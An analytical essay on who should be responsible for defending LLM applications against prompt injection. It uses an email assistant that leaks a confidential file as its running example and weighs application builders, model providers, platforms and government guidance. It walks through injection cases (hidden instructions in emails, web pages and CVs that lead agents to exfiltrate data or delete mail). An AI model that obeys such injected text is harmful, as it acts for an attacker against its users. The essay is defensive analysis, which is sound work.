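# Who is responsible for securing AI systems against prompt injection and other known vulnerabilities

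## Prompt injection, the parties involved and what responsibility means

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text instead of instructions from the software's developers or users. Security researchers have known of the flaw since 2022. Nobody has found a complete fix, and companies have meanwhile connected models to mailboxes, file stores and code repositories. Responsibility therefore means putting the available partial defences in place and being accountable when they fail. Several organisations are involved between a model's training and its use, and they disagree about which of them should be responsible.

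Machine learning had known flaws of this kind before language models became products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes adversarial examples and data poisoning. Adversarial examples are inputs altered so that a model misreads them, such as a stop sign taken for a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data.

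### How outside text becomes an instruction

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It adds that token to the sequence and predicts again. An application built on a model prepares the sequence it takes in. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software engineer Willison (2022) gives the example of a translation service. The developer writes a fixed instruction to translate text into French, and the application appends the user's text and sends both to the model. If the user's text tells the model to ignore the translation and print something else, the model may well do so. Riley Goodside, whose examples Willison was reporting, also tried a prompt that warned the model about instructions designed to trick it, but the attack still worked.

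Prompt injection works because nothing in the model's input reliably marks where the builder's words end and an outsider's begin. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this flaw to the fact that a model does not handle "data" and "instructions" separately and only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

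Model providers try to mark where each piece of text comes from by dividing the sequence into roles with special tags: one for the builder's standing instructions (the system prompt), one for the user, one for the model's own output, and one for material returned by tools such as a web search or a mailbox. They also train the model to rank these roles, so that it uses tool output as information but doesn't follow instructions in it. However, the tags are part of the same sequence as all the other text, and the model follows the ranking only to the extent that the training worked.

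Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far models rely on role tags to tell roles apart. They wrapped identical web text in each of the role tags and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they put an entire conversation about gardening inside user tags. The classifiers still identified the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, the same as under the correct tags. This result comes from one conversation and one open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They also found that the more strongly a command hidden in tool output registered as the role it imitated, the more often the attack succeeded. Style, which an attacker can copy, outweighed the provider's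 tags. The tags still have some value, and whoever runs the server has some control over them, because the server's software decides how incoming text becomes tokens, as Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*.

In 2022, Willison wished for an obvious remedy, a model that takes its instructions and its material through two separate inputs. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had this and was still open to injection through the second input. By April 2023 he had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that a less privileged outsider can get to act on their behalf.

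### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, represent the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the set of data segments (retrieved documents, emails, web pages, tool results). The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as material. An attacker's text x is a direct injection if it goes into u and an indirect one if it goes into a segment of d. In both cases, the attack succeeds when the model's response achieves the attacker's objective and in doing so breaks the rules in s or departs from what the user wanted in u.

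The translation example is a direct injection, where the person at the keyboard attacks the builder's product. David C gives an indirect example, in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The recruiter typed nothing wrong and may never see the line. The user is usually among the victims of an indirect injection. Most of the argument about responsibility concerns this kind, because the injured person could not have avoided the harm simply by behaving better.

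People often confuse both kinds with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its provider trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained about this in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by what is attacked. Jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters, while injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. If the application doesn't join them, the attack isn't injection.

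Researchers have not settled how jailbreaking and prompt injection relate. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass of injection or a goal of it. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the categories overlap but neither contains the other. In their account, an attacker who steers a support bot into recommending a competitor has used injection but not jailbreaking, because the bot has broken only the application's rules. Putting a forbidden question to a model is only jailbreaking if there is no system prompt to override.

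The second account is more useful for assigning responsibility because it shows whose rules the attacker broke. A jailbreak defeats rules that the model provider wrote and trained in, while an injection defeats instructions that the builder or the user wrote, and the forbidden act may be an ordinary one. For example, an email assistant routinely forwards files, so the provider cannot train the model to refuse all forwarding, even though forwarding a file is wrong when the order comes from a stranger.

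### How the flaw became public

The security company Preamble appears to have reported the flaw first. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble wrote privately to OpenAI, the provider of GPT-3, on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. It made the report public on 22 September, when the flaw was already publicly known. Goodside had posted his examples on 11 September, and the next day Willison had named the flaw after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Selvi (2022) gives the same order of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, and names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported the flaw in May. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area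 AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) claims to have named the vulnerability but states that he did not discover it.

Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, in which he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". The lack of a fix mattered little at the time because the models of 2022 had no connection to outside systems. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* concedes that the flaw then posed no critical threat to customers.

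*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first published study of indirect injection. It appeared in February 2023, as Microsoft and others were connecting models to search engines and office software. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues instead hid instructions from human readers in a web page, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them when it read the page. Prompts that Bing Chat's filters blocked when a user typed them got through when they arrived this way. The team also built a mock email assistant, in which one incoming message made the model read the user's address book and forward the message to the people in it. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that such attacks could work on a real product but not how often. That is enough to judge what a builder ought to have known, because anyone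 who has connected a model to a mailbox since the spring of 2023 could have read a published description of what could go wrong.

### The email assistant and the parties around it

The discussion from here on uses one example. A software firm builds an assistant that reads, summarises and answers email. It rents the model from a model provider and runs it on a cloud platform. A customer company buys the assistant and connects it to its mailboxes and shared files. A stranger then emails one of the company's employees. The email looks routine but contains an instruction for the assistant to find a confidential file and send it to an outside address. The next morning the employee asks the assistant to summarise her new mail. The application joins the firm's instructions, her request and the stranger's email into one sequence. The model produces a summary and a call to the send-mail tool with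 the file attached, and the application carries out the call.

The scenario is plausible. Damianakis and Psounis cite several exploits that vendors have confirmed, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking anything.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model and rents it out | The training, including how far the model favours the builder's instructions over text in an email; the role tags; any defence that comes with the model |
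| Platform provider | The cloud service that runs the model | The servers, the conversion of text into tokens, and the filters and logs at that level |
| Application builder | The software firm | The fixed instructions, what enters the sequence, which tools the model can call, and whether a person must approve a call |
| Deploying organisation | The customer company | Which mailboxes and files the assistant can reach, and which staff use it |
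| User | The employee | Her request, and any approval the application asks her for |
| Attacker | The stranger | The wording of one email |

In practice, one organisation often fills two of the rows. For example, a model provider may host its own model, or a large company may build its own assistant.

Several parties contributed to the theft in the example. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a model: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The customer company supplied the private data when it connected its files. The untrusted content came in through the mailbox, since anyone can write to an email address. The firm supplied the way out when it gave the model a tool for sending mail. The model provider supplied none of the three, but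 its model treated a sentence from a stranger as an instruction.

Knowledge, like control, is divided among the parties. The model provider cannot tell from the model alone whether a tool call will touch a demonstration account or a law firm's archive. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The customer company knows what its files are worth, but it did not train the model and cannot retrain it.

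### Four senses of responsibility

Calling someone responsible for the lost file can mean that they caused the weakness, that it was their job to defend against it, that they must answer for whether the job got done, or that the law makes them pay. People switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument, even though the meanings can apply to different parties.

The first sense of responsibility is causal. Ye and colleagues attribute prompt injection to the model's failure to keep track of where text came from. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that around 95% of the time the real flaw is what the builder allows the model to do once an injection has succeeded. The 95% is his own estimate, and Thacker, who earns rewards for finding security flaws, says that confusion about this costs him money. David C gives both descriptions in one post, defining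 prompt injection as something developers do when they join trusted and untrusted text and then tracing it to the nature of the model. The two accounts are compatible, since the file would have stayed where it was if the model had ignored the stranger's passage or if the application had been unable to send mail to strangers. Everyone whose different conduct would have prevented the loss is causally responsible, which in the example means nearly everyone, the stranger most of all.

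The task of defending against prompt injection can be assigned to more than one party. The model provider can train the model to resist injected text, the firm can make the application ask the employee before it sends anything outside, and the customer company can keep its most sensitive folders out of the application's reach. A party can be given one of these tasks even if it did not cause the weakness.

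Accountability means answering for whether the task was done, and it works best when it rests on one party. If the firm hires a contractor to test the assistant for injection, and the contractor tests only what users type and never tries a hostile email, the contractor has failed at the task, but the firm still has to explain to its customers why the product shipped in that state. A party can also be accountable for a risk that no one can remove. David C wants the people who own the risk inside an organisation to understand that some of it will remain whatever they buy, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

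Legal liability depends on contracts and statutes as well as on conduct. If the confidential file belonged to a client of the customer company, the client may have a claim against the company, because the two have a contract, but none against the model provider. Whether the company can then recover its losses from the firm depends on the contract between them.

The four senses of responsibility can therefore apply to different parties in this one incident. The model's inability to tell an email from an order is a cause, and it originates with the model provider. The contractor had the task of finding the hole, the firm is accountable for the product, and the customer company may bear the loss. Someone who argues that the model provider should bear the loss because its model helped cause the harm has moved from the first sense to the last and needs to justify that step. Someone who argues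 that the customer company is to blame for the weakness because it could have kept the file out of the assistant's reach also needs a justification. The usual justifications are that a party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, that it alone had the necessary information, that it profited from the risk, or that it had promised to deal with it.

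## The view that application builders are responsible

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells to application builders, states most bluntly that they must deal with prompt injection. Its Bedrock cloud service lets software firms rent models from several providers. *Prompt injection security*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, says that AWS secures the data centres, the network and Bedrock itself, while responsibility for preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection "lies with the customer". In the email example, the customer is the software firm that builds the assistant, not the company that later buys it. This division gives no duties to the organisation that trained the model, although AWS does advise builders to check that organisation's documentation.

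AWS limits its own duties by assigning this responsibility to application builders, so its statement alone is not enough reason to accept the view. But there are good arguments for the same conclusion, some of them from people with no commercial interest in it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

AWS compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which it also regards as an application-level problem. AWS sells database services too, and nobody expects it to prevent SQL injection in its customers' applications. The vendor supplies a secure database engine, and the developer writes safe queries.

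SQL is the language applications use to query a database. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of a program that looks up an account balance by customer name. The unsafe version appends whatever the visitor types to a fixed piece of SQL. A visitor who types a name followed by more SQL can change the query, for instance so that it matches every row in the table and the database returns everyone's balance. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer first defines the whole query, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name separately. The database then treats everything the visitor typed, including any SQL, as the name to search for. Almost every programming language supports parameterised queries.

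Developers who still build SQL queries by joining strings are solely to blame for the resulting injection attacks, because parameterized queries are easy to use and work whatever the visitor types. If prompt injection had a similarly easy and reliable fix, AWS's division of responsibility would be hard to fault.

### Control, context and the power to refuse

The case for holding builders responsible starts from their control over what a model can do. An email can make a model send a file only if someone, usually the builder, has given the model a tool for sending files. David C writes that a successful injection can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. Willison, who doesn't sell a model, told the analyst firm RedMonk that prompt injection affects the applications people build on language models rather than the models directly.

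Vercel, a web hosting company, turns this into a design rule in *Building secure AI agents*, which tells builders to assume that the attacker controls the entire prompt and to ask what the model could do if it obeyed. If the model could do something unacceptable, it shouldn't have that capability. The rule is useful because builders can apply it without estimating how often attacks succeed.

One argument for this view is that application builders know the context in which an agent acts better than model providers do. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI*, the leading laboratories accept that they should make their models harder to manipulate, but say they cannot understand the business context of an action. An agent that deletes files from Google Drive may be carrying out an attack or tidying up on request, and the laboratory can't tell which. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt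 injection* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing an agent to a human customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes fool the worker, so it uses other systems to cap the refunds. OpenAI recommends that builders ask what controls a human in the same job should have and implement those. A model provider could hardly choose the right cap for every shop that uses its model.

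Microsoft's guidance for its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents, calls security a shared responsibility but leaves developers to validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools. The framework sets no limits on the length of inputs or the rate of requests, because it "doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario". That remark is about overload and cost, but the right rules for human approval of tools also depend on the application. Microsoft says developers should consider whether a tool has side effects, touches sensitive data, does something irreversible or acts on many items at once. The same tool may send one email to a colleague or a client list to an outside address, so only someone who knows the application can decide when to require approval.

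This argument also gives some responsibility to the company that deploys the product. A software firm that sells its assistant to hundreds of companies knows that email can contain secrets, but only the customer knows which folder holds the merger plans. The firm can reasonably build the controls, but the customer has to provide some of the settings.

Finally, the builder can decide not to build, as David C advises where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The builder is the one party that sees the design while it is still easy to abandon. A model provider rents the same model to a recipe site and a hospital, and it can forbid broad classes of use in its terms, but it rarely sees a product's design before launch. The deploying organisation can decline to buy the product, but it has to rely largely on what the builder tells it.

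Refusing to build agents with a dangerous combination of powers is commercially difficult. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article from August 2026, explains that practitioners want agents that read their data, understand outside material and take action, which is the combination that permits theft. Pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained to be useful. This commercial pressure is real, but it doesn't clearly excuse the builder. A firm that gives its assistant these powers because customers will pay for them has taken the risk for profit, which is an ordinary reason to hold it accountable.

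### Why the comparison fails and what survives

David C wrote his post for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) because he considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous. He had noticed that security professionals with web application experience assumed the two were conceptually similar and could be fixed in similar ways. Similar fixes won't work, because a parameterised query enforces a distinction that the database already makes between the query it runs and the values it looks up, and a language model makes no such distinction. Builders can try to detect attacks or mark outside text as data, and providers can train models to give priority to instructions, but David C sees all of these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

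AWS's own engineers agree in *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a blog post about indirect prompt injection. They write that parameterised queries are an effective remedy for SQL injection, but that indirect prompt injection has no single remedy, and that the right mix of defences depends on an application's architecture and use. They give an example similar to the email one, in which a user asks for a summary of her mail and an instruction hidden in one message makes the agent delete her whole inbox.

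The comparison also leads to poor advice. The Bedrock documentation recommends using parameterised queries and not joining strings. This protects a database behind the application, but an assistant that summarises email has to put the email into the prompt. AWS also recommends removing special characters or escaping them, with escaping meaning that they are marked so that software reads them as plain text. OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping even against SQL injection, where the problem characters are known. A prompt injection may contain no special characters. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack written as a polite follow-up about a company restructuring. In testing, it succeeded 50% of the time with one particular user request.

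It is fair to blame developers for SQL injection only because a complete fix exists, they can easily apply it themselves, and the makers of databases and programming languages supplied it. Nobody has given application builders a comparable fix for prompt injection. If "the customer must prevent prompt injection" means that the customer must stop it from happening, AWS is asking for something that neither its customers nor AWS can do.

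David C's alternative is to treat the model as a "confused deputy". The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the systems architect Hardy described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

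Hardy asks who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The underlying trouble was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for his output. A user without rights to the billing file would have no token for it.

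The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the employee's authority and a stranger gets it to use that authority on the stranger's behalf. David C argues, however, that the kind of confusion seen at Tymshare can be fixed, while the model's cannot. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote a user's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. Nobody can do the same inside a language model, because the employee's request and the stranger's passage both feed into every word of the output. Asking the model on whose behalf it is sending an email gives no reliable answer.

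Application builders therefore have to reduce the assistant's authority outside the model. David C cites a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger can't open the company's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

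This rule is stricter than a more common recommendation. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) covers guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend that the existing access system block an agent from retrieving any record that its user couldn't retrieve through the normal interface, before the record reaches the model. This is sound, and it would stop an employee from persuading the assistant to show her the payroll. But it wouldn't stop the theft in the email example, because the employee was entitled to open the confidential file and to send mail. For that, the firm would also need their other main recommendation, a default-deny rule, under which software outside the model refuses any tool call that a policy hasn't expressly allowed.

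Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control." This principle supports the builder's duty better than the SQL comparison does. If nobody can make the model reliable, the software around it has to limit what the model can do after an injection succeeds, and the builder writes that software. The NCSC's position therefore weakens AWS's analogy but supports much of AWS's conclusion. The duty changes from preventing injection to limiting its damage, which a builder can do, even if imperfectly. OWASP similarly recommends giving each database account only the access it needs as a second line of defence against SQL injection, and this part of the comparison does apply to prompt injection.

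Hardy's story supports the builder view less clearly than David C's use of it might suggest. Hardy considers several checks that the compiler's developers could have added, such as scanning for the billing file's name, and rejects them all. He wanted a different operating system, in which the safe way to grant access was also the normal way. The modern equivalent would be a demand on platform providers. SC Media reports that no mainstream agent software has adopted the strongest designs for separating a model from its privileges, so that demand remains largely unmet.

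Government agencies also place duties on the organisations that run AI systems, as well as on those that build them. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* describes the NCSC's appeal as addressed to designers, builders and operators of AI systems. The joint guidance in NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) similarly covers organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents.

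### Whether small builders can carry the duty

Many builders are small firms, or individuals working with a rented model in their spare time. David C concedes that even experienced web developers don't understand prompt injection well. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, said that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). However skilled they are, builders who rent a model can test its behaviour but can't examine or change the provider's training.

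A dispute about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, shows what can happen when a supplier leaves a safeguard to thousands of developers. The flaw let attackers execute commands and was not a prompt injection, but the argument about responsibility is the same. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the security firm OX found more than ten high or critical vulnerabilities in products that used the protocol. Anthropic declined to change it. OX says that Anthropic considered cleaning the inputs to be the developer's job, though Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected". OX objects to relying on 200,000 developers to do the same job correctly. Even if each failure is the individual developer's fault, the supplier can predict that some developers will fail.

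Defenders of this view can reply that the main tasks it assigns to builders require no insight into the model. A developer doesn't need access to the training data to know that an assistant without an email tool can't send email. Builders can also choose their model, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises them to pick one that better resists indirect injection, while warning that agents can still be tricked. A firm that lacks the skill to limit an agent's access safely could sell a less powerful product instead.

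I expect this reply to work when the builder decides to leave out a tool, but it is weaker when the builder depends on settings that someone else chose.

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, an agent calls every tool without user approval unless the developer changes the default. On Bedrock, a builder can attach a "guardrail", a filter that checks for attacks, among other things. When AWS's engineers wrote their post, an attached guardrail checked the user's input and the agent's final answer, but not the tools' inputs or outputs. In the email example, the employee's request is innocent and the summary may look normal. The attack arrives through the tool that reads mail and is carried out with the tool that sends it, so the guardrail would miss both steps unless the firm added its own checks.

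Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested an agent that relied on such defaults. It built a travel assistant on Bedrock with AWS's standard orchestration, the software that decides when the model runs and which tools it calls. The assistant could book trips, read outside websites and remember earlier conversations, and the team used indirect injection to manipulate its memory. A builder who accepts the standard set-up therefore can't assume that the platform has dealt with the problem, though one demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work. It is reasonable to hold a small firm responsible for limiting damage if the platform clearly discloses the gaps in its defaults, but a platform that hides them shares the blame.

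### When the provider is the builder

A model provider that sells its own assistant or browser is also the application builder. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also builds ChatGPT and the Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* lists model training, automated monitoring, link checks and sandboxing among the company's defences. If an injected web page makes Atlas leak a user's data, OpenAI can't blame a separate application builder.

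The view that application builders are responsible still applies when one company both trains the model and builds the application, because the view assigns duties to roles and a company can hold both. OpenAI, which has both roles with ChatGPT, acts as the view requires. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. For the rest, OpenAI built Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

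But the example also shows a problem with a strict builder-only position, under which whoever trained the model has no responsibility for security. When OpenAI protects its own product, it works on both the model and the software around it, and it credits the model's training with stopping most attacks. An independent builder can secure the surrounding software in the same way, but it depends on the model's developer for the training.

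### What the software firm would have to do

Applied to the email assistant, the builder view gives the software firm these tasks:

- Decide whether the product should exist in this form, and refuse uses whose owners couldn't tolerate a successful injection.
- Retrieve only mail and files that the employee may open, and enforce this before any text reaches the model.
- Withdraw access to confidential files and outside addresses while the assistant is handling a stranger's email.
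- Fix the list of permitted actions from the employee's request before the assistant reads the mail. A request for a summary would then never lead to a call to the send-mail tool.
- Check every tool call in ordinary software, treat the recipient and attachment chosen by the model as untrusted, and refuse anything that no rule allows.
- Ask the employee to approve outgoing mail and deletions, and show her the actual recipient and attachment.
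- Keep text from emails out of the system prompt, and run any filter on the emails themselves as well as on her request.
- Test the assistant with hostile emails before launch.
- Log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigate failed calls, which David C considers a possible early sign of an attacker refining an attack.
- Prepare to revoke the assistant's credentials and block its outgoing traffic when something goes wrong.
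- Tell the customer company which risks remain, and give it the settings to keep its most sensitive folders out of reach.

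## The view that model providers are responsible

None of the tasks on that list would make the model less likely to follow instructions in the stranger's email. The firm can remove the send-mail tool or require approval before it is used, but it rents the model and cannot change how it processes text. People who hold model providers responsible think the firm, like every other customer of the same provider, is working around a defect in a component that someone else made.

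### A defect in a shared part

Research on the causes of prompt injection supports this view. Ye and colleagues and David C both trace the flaw to how the model works, which a builder cannot correct. If the model is closed, so that the provider keeps it on servers it controls, only the provider can change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, describe the same split between providers and developers. A provider can retrain its model, while a developer can add warnings to the prompt, attach a detector or restrict what the system does. Warnings protect far less well than training. To train a model against injection, the provider takes ordinary examples, each an instruction with accompanying data, and inserts a stray instruction into the data in half of them. It then trains the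 model to give the answer it would have given without the inserted instruction.

In their own method, the provider adds five new tokens to the model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent them, about 20,000 in all, leaving the model's existing parameters unchanged. Training minimises −log p(y | [t; x]), where x is the input, t is the five tokens placed before it, and y is the right answer. This makes the right answer more probable even when x contains an injection. Developers can then put the tokens before the input to get the protection, or leave them out to use the original model.

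The training took an hour on four data-centre graphics processors for models of seven or eight billion parameters. The largest commercial models would need more computation, and someone has to keep finding new attacks to train on. Chen and colleagues made no effort to reduce the cost, remarking that a provider such as OpenAI is generally wealthy.

A provider can build protection into a model once, and every application that moves to the new version benefits, including those whose developers have never heard of prompt injection. Otherwise, security depends on thousands of firms getting their own defences right. OX objected to this when Anthropic left a safeguard to the developers using its Model Context Protocol.

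The provider is also better placed to learn about attacks. A software firm that looks for hostile emails sees only those that reach its own customers, while a provider whose model runs in thousands of products can compare attacks across them, where its contracts let it read the traffic. The provider can also test each version of the model before release. OpenAI, for example, can report that training defeats most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT. A firm that uses another company's model has no comparable record unless the provider shares one.

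These arguments give the provider work to do, but they don't yet show that it should pay for losses if it does that work incompletely. The theft required both the model's confusion and the firm's send-mail tool, so identifying the root cause doesn't settle who should bear the loss. The economics of accidents offers a way to decide.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to spend money on prevention. The economist Steven Shavell later modelled how much care each side takes under different liability rules.

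Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that 10,000 builders rent one model and each expects to lose $20,000 a year to prompt injection, or $200 million between them. The provider can spend $10 million on the model, which removes a share *e* of the loss at every builder. Each builder can instead spend $2,000 on controls in its own software, $20 million in all, and those controls prevent 80% of whatever loss the model leaves. The total cost, in millions of dollars, is:

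- 10 + 200(1 − *e*) if only the provider acts
- 20 + 40 = 60 if only the builders act
- 30 + 40(1 − *e*) if both act

| Share of loss the model fix removes (illustrative) | Provider alone | Builders alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $30m | $60m | $34m |
| 50% | $110m | $60m | $50m |
| 10% | $190m | $60m | $66m |

If the model fix removes 90% of the loss, the provider should act alone. It would spend $10 million to save $180 million, and builders who added their own controls would spend $20 million to save only another $16 million. If the fix removes only 10%, the builders should act alone, because once their controls are in place, the provider would spend $10 million to save just $4 million. With these figures, both should act when the fix removes between 25% and 87.5% of the loss.

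The number of builders is the same in every row. Scale lowers the cost of the provider's fix to $1,000 per builder, compared with $2,000 for a builder's own controls. But an argument from scale alone is incomplete, because the answer depends on how well the fix works.

That quantity is the share of losses prevented. It can be much lower than the share of attacks the model resists, because an attacker can send more than one email. If the model resists 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded emails has an 88% chance that at least one works.

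The same defence could also rank near the top of the table against one kind of attacker and in the middle against another. In Chen and colleagues' largest test, their tokens held the average success rate of simple, hand-written injections to 0.24%. Against attacks that a computer had optimised to beat the model, the tokens reduced the rate only from 95.2% to 48.8%. Such optimisation generally requires access to the model's parameters, so an outsider would find it harder against a closed model.

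The argument for making the provider pay for losses, rather than just asking it to prevent them, is that the $180 million saved in the first row belongs to other people. Preventing losses that fall on others is profitable for a provider only if builders can recognise a safer model and will pay more for it. But if the provider pays for every loss, a builder has little reason to spend $2,000 on controls, a problem Shavell analysed for accidents that both sides can help prevent. The standard remedy in economic models of such accidents is to make the provider pay unless the builder failed to take reasonable care, which gives both a reason to take precautions, as in the middle row.

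### Secure by design and the 2023 guidelines

Governments had moved towards a similar position on ordinary software before they applied it to AI. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy held that end users bear "too great a burden" for dealing with cyber risks. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, noted this that April when it and nine other agencies published their first "secure by design" principles. Security MEA's *Secure by Design*, an article by a security vendor, quotes the strategy's aim of moving the burden to the organisations "most capable and best positioned to reduce risks for all of us". This is close to Calabresi's test, although the most capable party isn't always the one that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost.

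The Australian Signals Directorate's *Overview* reproduces the October 2023 version, in which the agencies expressly include makers of AI models. They want responsibility "placed upstream, with the manufacturers", because it is most likely to prevent compromises there. They complain that manufacturers patch one flaw but leave the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and that many ship products with security controls switched off.

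One of the agencies' main demands is that manufacturers remove whole classes of flaw at the root, for example by using parameterised queries, but no model provider has an equivalent for prompt injection. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in which CISA repeats the demand but also wants software producers to publish roadmaps for the classes they haven't yet eliminated. Model providers could at least publish a roadmap for prompt injection.

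Agencies from 18 countries applied the programme to AI in NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. CISA (2023) announced the guidelines that November and said they cover all types of AI system, not only the most advanced. The guidelines list prompt injection among the new kinds of vulnerability. They say that providers of AI components should "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down ...", because users typically lack the visibility or expertise to understand, evaluate or address the risks. Users include both end users and companies that build an outside AI component into their own products. In the email example, the software firm is therefore a user of the model, and the model provider should take responsibility for the firm's security.

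But the software firm is also a provider, because it supplies the customer company. NCSC and its partners wrote their Guidelines mainly for organisations like this firm, which use a model that someone else hosts. They expect such an organisation to check the model provider's security and to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) reads the Guidelines as giving primary responsibility to developers of AI systems instead of users. That reading is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the model provider or the software firm is primarily responsible, because both develop AI systems and both have responsibilities to those further down the supply chain.

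The Guidelines are also weaker than a rule that makes providers liable for losses. Under them, providers should build in protections "where possible". Where providers cannot mitigate a risk, they should tell users which risks those users and their customers are accepting, and advise them on using the component securely. If nobody can fully fix a flaw, a provider could meet this standard by training its model as well as it knows how and publishing a frank warning, but the software firm would still carry the remaining risk.

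Official guidance on agents has not repeated the 2023 sentence about users further down the chain. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, including NCSC New Zealand, wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies accept that agents inherit their models' vulnerabilities, and give the example of an injected instruction in a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They assign duties to the developers, vendors and operators of agents, and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want each organisation's policies to define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, but do not propose an answer themselves.

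The agencies still list the 2023 Guidelines as further reading, so the change looks more like a shift of audience than a retraction. But it leaves a gap, because the agencies recommend that developers and vendors of agents create adversarial examples for training, which a firm that rents a closed model can't fully do without the model provider's help.

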